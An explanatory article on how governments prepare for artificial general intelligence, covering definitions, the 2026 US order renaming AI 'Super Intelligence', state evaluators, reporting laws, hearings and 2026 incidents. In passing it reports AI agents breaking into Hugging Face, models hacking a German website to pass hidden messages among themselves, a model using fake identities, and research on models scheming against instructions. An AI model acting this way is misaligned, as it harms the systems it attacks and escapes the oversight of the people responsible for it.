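# How Governments Prepare for Artificial General Intelligence

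## What does it mean for a government to prepare for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Some AI developers expect it within a few years, while other researchers expect it to take decades or to require a technical approach that nobody has found yet. A government prepares for AGI by putting in place the plans, legal powers, staff and equipment it would need if AI capabilities changed quickly. Much of this is ordinary government work, such as testing AI models, reading forecasts, rehearsing emergencies and working out how to pay unemployment benefit if several occupations shrink at once.

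The two kinds of organisation that matter most are frontier developers and state evaluators. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google (through Google DeepMind). State evaluators are government bodies that test those models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers hold the models and see any new ability first, while evaluators have only the access that a developer grants or a law requires. Much of the difficulty of preparing for AGI comes from this unequal access.

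### What counts as AGI

The definition above comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a stricter standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without someone steering it. The charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, so physical labour seems to count too.

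*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, grades systems by how they perform against skilled adults over a wide range of cognitive tasks, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The paper classed the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, a level below "competent" that roughly matches an unskilled person. It rates autonomy on a separate scale because it treats autonomy as a choice about how people use a system.

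Suppose a company releases a model that does the desk work of a typical accountant, paralegal or analyst about as well as they do, as long as someone sets up each task and checks the result. If those jobs are typical of cognitive work in general, the model meets RAND Europe's definition of AGI and rates as "competent" on Google DeepMind's scale, but it is not AGI under OpenAI's charter. These results differ only because the definitions do. The OpenAI and RAND Europe definitions also both use the word "most" without making clear whether it means most tasks, most hours or most wages. If a law came into force "when AGI arrives", courts would have to settle these questions at a bad time.

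Negele and colleagues concede that people dispute the term and that some writers prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Officials can only confirm such effects once they are living through them. Still, the effects matter more to a government than the definition, and they could come before AGI does. Suppose an AI system could replace scientists and engineers but was mediocre at everything else. Researchers are well under one per cent of the world's workers, so the system would fall far short of "most economically useful" work by any measure. Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. If they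 are right, a defence ministry could face new classes of weapon before AGI arrived.

The example is less contrived than it looks, because AI abilities are uneven. Negele and colleagues describe 2025 models that could sometimes automate hours of a junior software engineer's work but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models soon overcome particular weaknesses like that one, but there is no reason to expect them to overcome every weakness at the same time.

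Superintelligence is further off than AGI. In the technical literature, it means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The term has needed a caveat since September 2026.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official word

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires US executive branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Agencies don't have to change older documents, and statutes keep the old term. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text of the order.

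Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, described the president as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". The order's definition clause, which is the part with legal force, sets no threshold of ability, although the opening section reads like a claim about capability, with its talk of frontier systems that represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". The clause gives SI the meaning that AI already has in a US statute. In the text on CounselStack, a legal database, that is a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have defined, which would seem to include a program that suggests films. Trump's AI order of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), took its definition from the same paragraph of the statute, so the new order changed the label but not the technology it covers.

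Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as he told the UN General Assembly (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) advises clients that the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties. The order does give the president's science adviser 60 days, a deadline that passed in late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition reflecting the capabilities it attributes to the technology. SI may therefore acquire its own legal meaning, though only Congress could enact the definition, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US-listed companies, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times'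 *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) had no details from the regulator and noted that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a US federal document from late 2026 may be entirely about AI without mentioning the term. An office with "Super Intelligence" in its name is not evidence that superintelligence exists, or that its officials think it does.

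### Preparing, regulating and adopting

Preparing for AGI is different from regulating AI companies, though people often treat them as the same. Regulation places duties on those who build or sell AI, such as requiring a developer to run a safety test before a release. Preparation concerns what the state itself can do. It matters most when something goes wrong even though a company has followed every rule, or when the system at fault comes from a foreign developer not covered by the rules.

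The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, but Negele and colleagues still conclude that Europe is underprepared. They find that its institutions have a limited view of frontier progress, that it hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that EU and national strategies do not fit together. They write that Europe cannot treat AGI as "a mere regulatory challenge". The computing figure is debatable evidence of poor preparation, because it measures economic strength, and a country with almost no AI industry might have an excellent emergency plan. The finding about awareness is harder to dismiss, since a government cannot respond to a capability it has not heard of.

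Adopting AI in public services is also different from preparing for AGI. On the day of the renaming order, Trump launched America.gov, a portal where people ask questions about federal services in plain language. According to MeriTalk, it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and will later add passport renewal and enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme. National Law Review interprets the two orders as favouring adoption and modernisation over a new regulatory framework. Such a portal may well improve services, and the officials who run it will learn something about AI, but they won't learn from it what next year's models can do. It may also add to the work of preparing, because a service that depends on two companies' models needs a fallback in case one of them fails.

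Preparation and regulation overlap. A law that requires developers to report serious incidents, for example, both regulates them and informs the state. But a government can also prepare without regulating anyone. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian federal systems. Arnold & Porter count the same order among the administration's voluntary alternatives to comprehensive regulation. Securing the government's own networks is clearly a form of preparation, and it would have some value even if AGI never came.

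### Finding out, planning, acting

To prepare for AGI, a government needs to do three things. It needs to find out what frontier models can do, through briefings from developers, testing by state evaluators and legal reporting requirements. It needs to decide in advance how to respond to what it learns, though forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. And it needs staff on call, legal powers and working equipment to carry out its decisions.

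Evaluation, planning and legal powers depend on one another. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a newly released model can break into the control systems of power stations. If no plan names the person who decides what happens next, officials pass the warning between ministries without a decision. If there is a plan but nobody has the legal power to make the developer restrict the model, the government can only ask. A government with plans and powers but no evaluator would learn of the danger only when an attack caused a blackout.

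Negele and colleagues define preparedness differently, as strategic awareness, competitive positioning and the robustness of current policy. Strategic awareness is the result of finding out, and robust policy is close to planning. Competitive position (chips, energy, talent, capital) belongs to a wider argument about whether a state without its own AI industry can have any leverage over AI companies and the countries that have such an industry. That argument is serious, but a state in a weak competitive position can still do all three tasks above to some standard.

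### How wide should preparation be?

In the narrowest sense, preparing for AGI means writing one emergency plan, like those governments keep for pandemics and floods. This approach is appealing because a small team can finish the plan. But it treats AGI as an event with a beginning and an end, so a slow collapse in demand for office work would never trigger the plan.

RAND Europe's proposal is broader. Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to appoint a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing to write an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months. The report would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI and stay sovereign, how its institutions and societies can get ready for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. The proposal is mainly to have someone with authority work out what Europe should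 do, which may be the right first step for a union of 27 governments that have not agreed on what the problem is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, have by far the widest agenda. Their target is the view that everything hangs on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend: fail at it and humanity loses control for good, succeed and AI will solve the remaining problems. They think this leaves out most of what a government would have to deal with. Their paper imagines a century of progress packed into a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would have taken less than four months, and institutions that deliberate at the old speed would have had those four months to think about it. The "grand challenges" that the authors expect in such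 a period include:

- seizure of power by AI systems, or by the people who control them
- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms
- the legal and moral standing of digital beings
- ownership of resources in space
- damage to a society's ability to tell what is true
- sharing out a sudden abundance

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if alignment succeeds, governments can't leave everything else to a superintelligent adviser, because some challenges would arrive before the adviser did and some chances to act close early. For example, a treaty on who owns what in space is easier to agree on before anyone is able to go and take what they want.

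How much of this a government should accept depends largely on whether progress would be as fast as the argument assumes. If laboratory experiments, clinical trials and factory construction slow technology down even when the ideas are good, a century of progress will not fit into a decade, and much of the agenda can wait for ordinary politics. Officials also have little attention to spare, and a ministry needs an out-of-hours telephone number for the frontier developers before it needs a working group on digital minds. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because an emergency plan built around a single kind of catastrophe leaves a government unready for the others.

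### How AGI entered government business, 2023–2026

- On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises as a direction to the federal government to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
- In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the institute that became AISI.
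- In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum, available from govinfo, that describes AI as "an era-defining technology".
- In January 2025 Trump, back in office, ordered an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in the words that the Federal Register printed.
- In 2025 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050 and that "now we expect this to happen already next year", a remark that Negele and colleagues quote.
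- On 16 December 2025 RAND Europe published its call for an AGI preparedness plan.
- In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cyber defence.
- On 29 September 2026 he signed the renaming order and, with the leaders of six technology companies, a voluntary accord on controls and audits for frontier models.
- On 4 October 2026, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported, he put his Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new body for the subject.
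- On 5 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force against the criminal and foreign misuse of AI, the subject of Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).
- By 1 December 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats who had won both houses of Congress in the November elections were promising investigations of AI companies.

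## How do governments learn what frontier AI can do?

Most of what a government knows about a frontier model comes from the company that trained it, through briefings, government testing or reports required by law. Officials also hear from scientists who speak to legislators, campaigners who ask for meetings, and expert panels that summarise published research. These outsiders are freer than developers to say unwelcome things, but few have used unreleased models.

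### Briefings by developers

The simplest channel is a meeting between a developer's executives or policy staff and a minister, official or legislator. The developer decides what to bring, which may be a live demonstration, test scores or just an opinion about next year's models. These meetings are normally voluntary on both sides.

UK ministers often meet with industry about AI. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counted at least 530 such meetings in government disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of them, about five a week. In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. lgonza belongs to a community that works with ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and so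 has a reason to stress the imbalance, but the disclosures are public and anyone can repeat the count. They list the organisation and subject of each meeting but not what the minister saw, so the frequent meetings could mean that the department is well informed or that it is heavily lobbied.

A developer can show a government more in a classified session than in an open meeting, where it will show only what it is willing to make public. A classified session admits only people whom the government has cleared to hear secrets, so the company can describe, say, an unrepaired weakness that its model found in a power grid's software, and intelligence officers can add what they know about who might exploit it. But the people who attend can't repeat what they heard, so a legislator who comes out alarmed can't explain why in a debate. A "closed" or "private" briefing keeps out the press and the public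 but need not involve official secrets, and those present usually talk to reporters afterwards.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official who now campaigns on AGI, called for "radical transparency" between developers and the US government, including more classified tests for weapons uses and loss of control. Members of Congress would receive the results. Beall thought many in Washington were unaware that AGI could come soon, and he partly blamed AI researchers who had avoided the capital for fear that officials would respond by speeding up the technology.

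When reporting is voluntary, the company chooses what to leave out and when to disclose the rest. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September, it emerged that OpenAI's models had also hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials had learned of the May incident weeks before it became public and "kept it under wraps". OpenAI may have had good reasons to investigate first, but a government that relied on voluntary reports would have spent those weeks with an outdated picture of what the models could do.

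Legislators learn of some disclosures only by chance, through social media. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on social media that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders responded the same day by calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Such a post can alert legislators but contains very little that a ministry can verify.

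### Testing by AISI and CAISI

State evaluators exist so that officials don't have to take a developer's word for what its models can do. AISI is part of the UK's technology department, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Neither began with the legal power to demand a model from a company, so they negotiate for access. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The terms of access matter a great deal, including how many days the evaluators get, whether they test the final version or an earlier one, and whether the company switches off safeguards that could hide what the model can do.

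Governments need no such agreement to examine models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can download and run these models. This allowed CAISI to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and publish the results in September 2025. So a government may find it easier to examine a foreign competitor's open model than the most capable closed model made in its own country.

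The evaluators mostly measure dangerous abilities. They give a model tasks in hacking, biology or chemistry, run each task many times and count the successes. They also test whether it can work for long periods without help, and whether they can get around its safeguards with prompts. Each score applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and a set number of attempts. If the evaluators run out of time, or give the model poor tools, the score will be lower than a determined user could achieve.

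AISI is part of a ministry, so it can give ministers its findings without publishing them. Outsiders seldom learn when this happens, and publication comes later. In an early joint exercise, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release on 22 October 2024 and published their report on 19 November. Parliament, other governments and companies that had already adopted the model had to wait those four weeks for the findings.

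A finding from 2026 shows that delays can also occur in government after a result is made public. AISI published a report in which, as Irwin described it, an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". By 4 September the American press had reported it as one of a series of alarming results about AI agents. But the US Senate, one chamber of the legislature with the most power over frontier developers, was in recess until 14 September.

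### Legal reporting duties

Since 2025 the European Union and some US states have made part of this reporting compulsory. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and developers can choose to sign a code of practice that details one way of complying with it. In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

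| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That a model has reached, or will reach, the training-computation threshold for "systemic risk" (10²⁵ operations) | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
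| EU code of practice, model report | How the model works and behaves, its risks, the tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU code of practice, first incident report | What happened and what harm it caused | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
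| California SB 53, transparency report | Basic facts about each new frontier model and, from the largest developers, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | By release |
| California SB 53, internal use | Summary of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
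| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours in the urgent case |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

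California's internal-use summaries may be the most useful item in the table for a government worried about AGI. A company could use a model in its own research for months before selling it, and a report triggered by release would miss that period. But the summaries go to a state emergency agency and are exempt from California's public records law. The agency may share incident reports with the federal government but isn't required to.

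What developers must report also depends on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. Finally, it counts a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the case of the German website, nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably small. On a plain reading, OpenAI would therefore have had to tell California only if the agents' behaviour met that last description, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

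These reports are still the developers' own accounts. The EU code goes furthest towards an independent check, since it normally expects signatories to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but they must then show the AI Office that they comply with the Act in another way. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but doesn't require them to use any.

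### Hearings, letters and closed sessions

Legislators depend on other people's testing even more than ministers do. The US Congress closed its advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office has done part of that work since 2019 and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. In an interview for Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, a specialist on Congress, called the team "better than nothing".

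Public hearings leave a fuller record than less formal meetings. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights webcast its questioning of the academics Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy about AI and published a transcript, so anyone could compare the witnesses' claims with what happened later. In January 2026, an all-party group of British parliamentarians held a less formal meeting with Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of the idea that today's language models lead to human-level AI. *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one account of that meeting, published by CMS, a law firm that sits on the group's advisory board.

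What hearings cover also depends on the interests of the members asking questions. At a roundtable of a US House subcommittee in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic fakes, and a third about military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds, according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Those are reasonable worries, but dividing an hour among them leaves little time to discuss what the next model will be able to do. Members can concentrate when the subject is narrower. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until "we know it's safe".

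Legislators can also put questions in writing. In January 2026, a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, took nine days to answer one about AGI safety. He replied that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but that the government must take the possibility seriously (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). From this, Parliament learned the government's attitude but nothing about any model. Senator Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was more pointed. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that it had 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with a deadline of 1 October. A letter can't compel an answer, though a committee with subpoena power can follow it up.

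The best-known closed session of the year was a briefing at the Capitol on 16 September 2026, which Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Senator Sanders had invited members of both parties to hear about what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face breach. Nearly everyone who came was a Democrat, and the only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, as the Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

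Because it was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody testified under oath and there is no transcript, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) pointed out. News reports differ on where Hinton gave his most quoted warning, that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) placed it inside the briefing, while SBS and HuffPost Greece reported that he said it to reporters afterwards. He argued to the press that AI now designs better AI and that many researchers expect superintelligence within a few years, where they used to say decades.

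The session clearly moved some of those present. Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that only minutes remained to gain meaningful control over AI agents, and Kennedy said that even a one per cent chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention. It is harder to tell what they learned. Hinton is exceptionally well qualified, but he left Google in 2023 and is therefore an outsider on unreleased models. Cotra's evidence about the breach could have been the most informative part of the evening for a legislator, but it is also the part that an unrecorded briefing preserves least.

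A week later, on 23 September, the UN Security Council heard from AI developers. France convened the session, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, the Council had first met on AI risks in 2023 and met again in 2024.

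Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify results, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The last request implies that no such system exists. Bengio urged governments not to accept "the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

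Delangue may have told the diplomats the most about present capabilities. Mint reported his account of the July attack, in which his company defended itself with AI, using a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. A defence ministry can act on that, for instance by checking whether its own defenders would face the same restrictions in an emergency. The rest of the session was mostly about what governments should do, with familiar disagreements. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and urged each government to build its own expertise, which would at least improve the first two channels.

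### Briefings by advocates

Campaign groups ask for meetings too. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published more than most about how its meetings go. Its staff started approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counted 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with their staff only. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

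*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), an earlier article by the same adviser, describes her briefings, for which she usually had 45 minutes. She started with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading companies called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories. She then explained how developers train AI systems without fully understanding them, and presented research in which models had schemed against their instructions, along with opinion polls and press cuttings. All of this material was public, and the statement was the most persuasive part of it.

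Her impression was that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian was confident that if a system were too dangerous, the company's board would stop it. MPs have three to five staff, who are largely busy with constituents, and some peers have none. The staffing levels are easier to verify than her percentage, and they would explain why parliamentarians know little about AI even if they are curious about it.

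At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to sign a statement that refers to the risk of extinction. Signatories also assert that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". But by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. This is good evidence that political insiders had misjudged what their colleagues would say in public.

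The signatures are weaker evidence of learning. In 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met signed. lgonza later gave a rate of about 48.5 per cent, but this left out politicians who already supported the cause or who signed without a meeting, so the two figures may not be comparable. García Martínez also found that signing became easier once 40 or 50 others had signed, because members saw colleagues they trusted on the list. A signature may therefore reflect a colleague's judgement more than anything in the briefing. Nobody tested what the parliamentarians knew before and after the briefings, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the email.

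ControlAI writes on its US page that it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff". lgonza counts 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 offices. Both can be true, but 18 is a small share of the 535 members, and a reader who saw only the first figure could think ControlAI had briefed many more of them.

ControlAI's briefings are advocacy, and it doesn't claim that they present the other side's case. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms had lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Legislators who hear from both learn two positions, but neither group is likely to bring them results from independent tests.

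### Expert syntheses

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, is the fullest neutral summary available to officials. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the known safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about policy use the same document. Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contribute, and the UK provides the secretariat. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and by international bodies such as the EU and the UN advises on drafts, but the writers control the content. The second full edition came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

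Officials do use it. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the first edition in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in 2025, in which he called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic". García Martínez then quoted Kyle to parliamentarians. A laboratory's finding can thus reach a backbench MP through several people who vouch for it.

The drawback is that each edition takes a long time to produce, because the writers rely mainly on published research and then have to draft, consult and revise. The February 2026 edition came out too early to cover the Hugging Face breach that summer. Shorter updates between editions, such as the two in late 2025, help, but they can't include what companies keep private. The UN has added its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. It reads the same publications, so it will add legitimacy with more countries before it adds much information.

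### What do legislators know about AGI?

Surveys give a rough idea of what officials know about AI. In a June 2023 YouGov poll of British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23 per cent felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, while 44 per cent felt optimistic about it. The question was about AI in general, and the answers measure confidence rather than knowledge. In the United States, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023 and found a significant rise in support for regulating AI, with Republicans consistently less favourable. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and being able to try it may have influenced officials more than any briefing did.

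No comparable poll asked members of Congress about AGI, but *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) examined their public statements. In January 2026, its author used Anthropic's model Claude to find the statements and score how seriously members took AGI. Awareness was not widespread, and it did not follow party lines. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. These results measure what members choose to talk about, and a member who has said nothing in public may still have attended a classified briefing. A language model's scores also need checking by hand.

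The people who advise on security appear to expect AGI soon. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, put 70 questions to 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the legislative branch. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032. Within ten years, 33 per cent expected AI to be operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Forty per cent saw at least a five per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

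The respondents were already engaged with AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The think tank's own summaries also overstate the results in places. Mauro (2026) recorded in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the lead author, speaking at the launch, described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although only a third expected it to escape for good. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed just before the Hugging Face breach became known, so opinions may have hardened since.

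In written answers, some respondents complained of a "dependence on industry voices" and of having "no independent capacity for evaluation". The second complaint is odd in a country that has CAISI. Perhaps they meant that CAISI is too small or that its results don't reach them.

Some officials also use AI as a source of information. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. In it, 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. The figure covers all topics, but an official who asks a chatbot how capable frontier AI has become is again getting the answer from a developer's product.

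### The channels compared

| Channel | From whom, to whom | What it contains | Compulsory? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer briefings | Companies to ministers, officials and some legislators | Demonstrations, test scores, expectations | No | Whatever the company prefers to hold back, and incidents it is still investigating |
| State testing | AISI and CAISI to their own governments, later partly to the public | Measured dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Mostly no; open-weight models need no consent | Models and versions the evaluators never received, and abilities they had no time to find |
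| Legal reports | Companies to the EU's AI Office or to state agencies | Model reports, risk summaries, incidents | Yes, above set thresholds | Events below the legal definition of an incident, and independent checks in most cases |
| Hearings and closed sessions | Scientists, executives and officials to legislators or diplomats | Testimony, warnings, answers to questions | Only under subpoena or similar powers | Test data; for closed sessions, any public record |
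| Advocates' briefings | Campaign groups to legislators and staff | Public evidence chosen to support a policy | No | The opposing case and anything unpublished |
| Expert syntheses | Independent scientists to all governments | Reviewed summaries of published research | No | The most recent months and companies' private results |

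## How well did developers inform governments in three cases from 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic told US officials that its latest model was unusually good at finding security flaws. OpenAI told Australia in September that one of its agents had got into a government website without permission. By the start of December, American AI companies had told US agencies about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use.

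The evidence for the three cases is uneven. Australia's government has released almost 100 pages of its own emails and text messages, while much of the American account comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", as Reuters reported. The company feared that hackers would use the model to attack banks and other critical infrastructure, so it did not release the model to the public. Instead, it first gave access to about 40 companies and organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

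- Before this limited release, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on what the model could do in attack and defence. A company official gave this account anonymously in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The official said the talks had included staff from CAISI and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. In public, Anthropic spoke more generally of discussions with US officials.
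- On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury and warned them about the cyber risks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for the guest list, which included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. The meeting itself is not in doubt, because Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed it on television.
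- On 10 April Canada's finance ministry and central bank met the country's bankers. A ministry spokesperson told Reuters that they had discussed the new model.
- On 14 April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, wrote in an email that his office was setting up protections that could let agencies start using Mythos.
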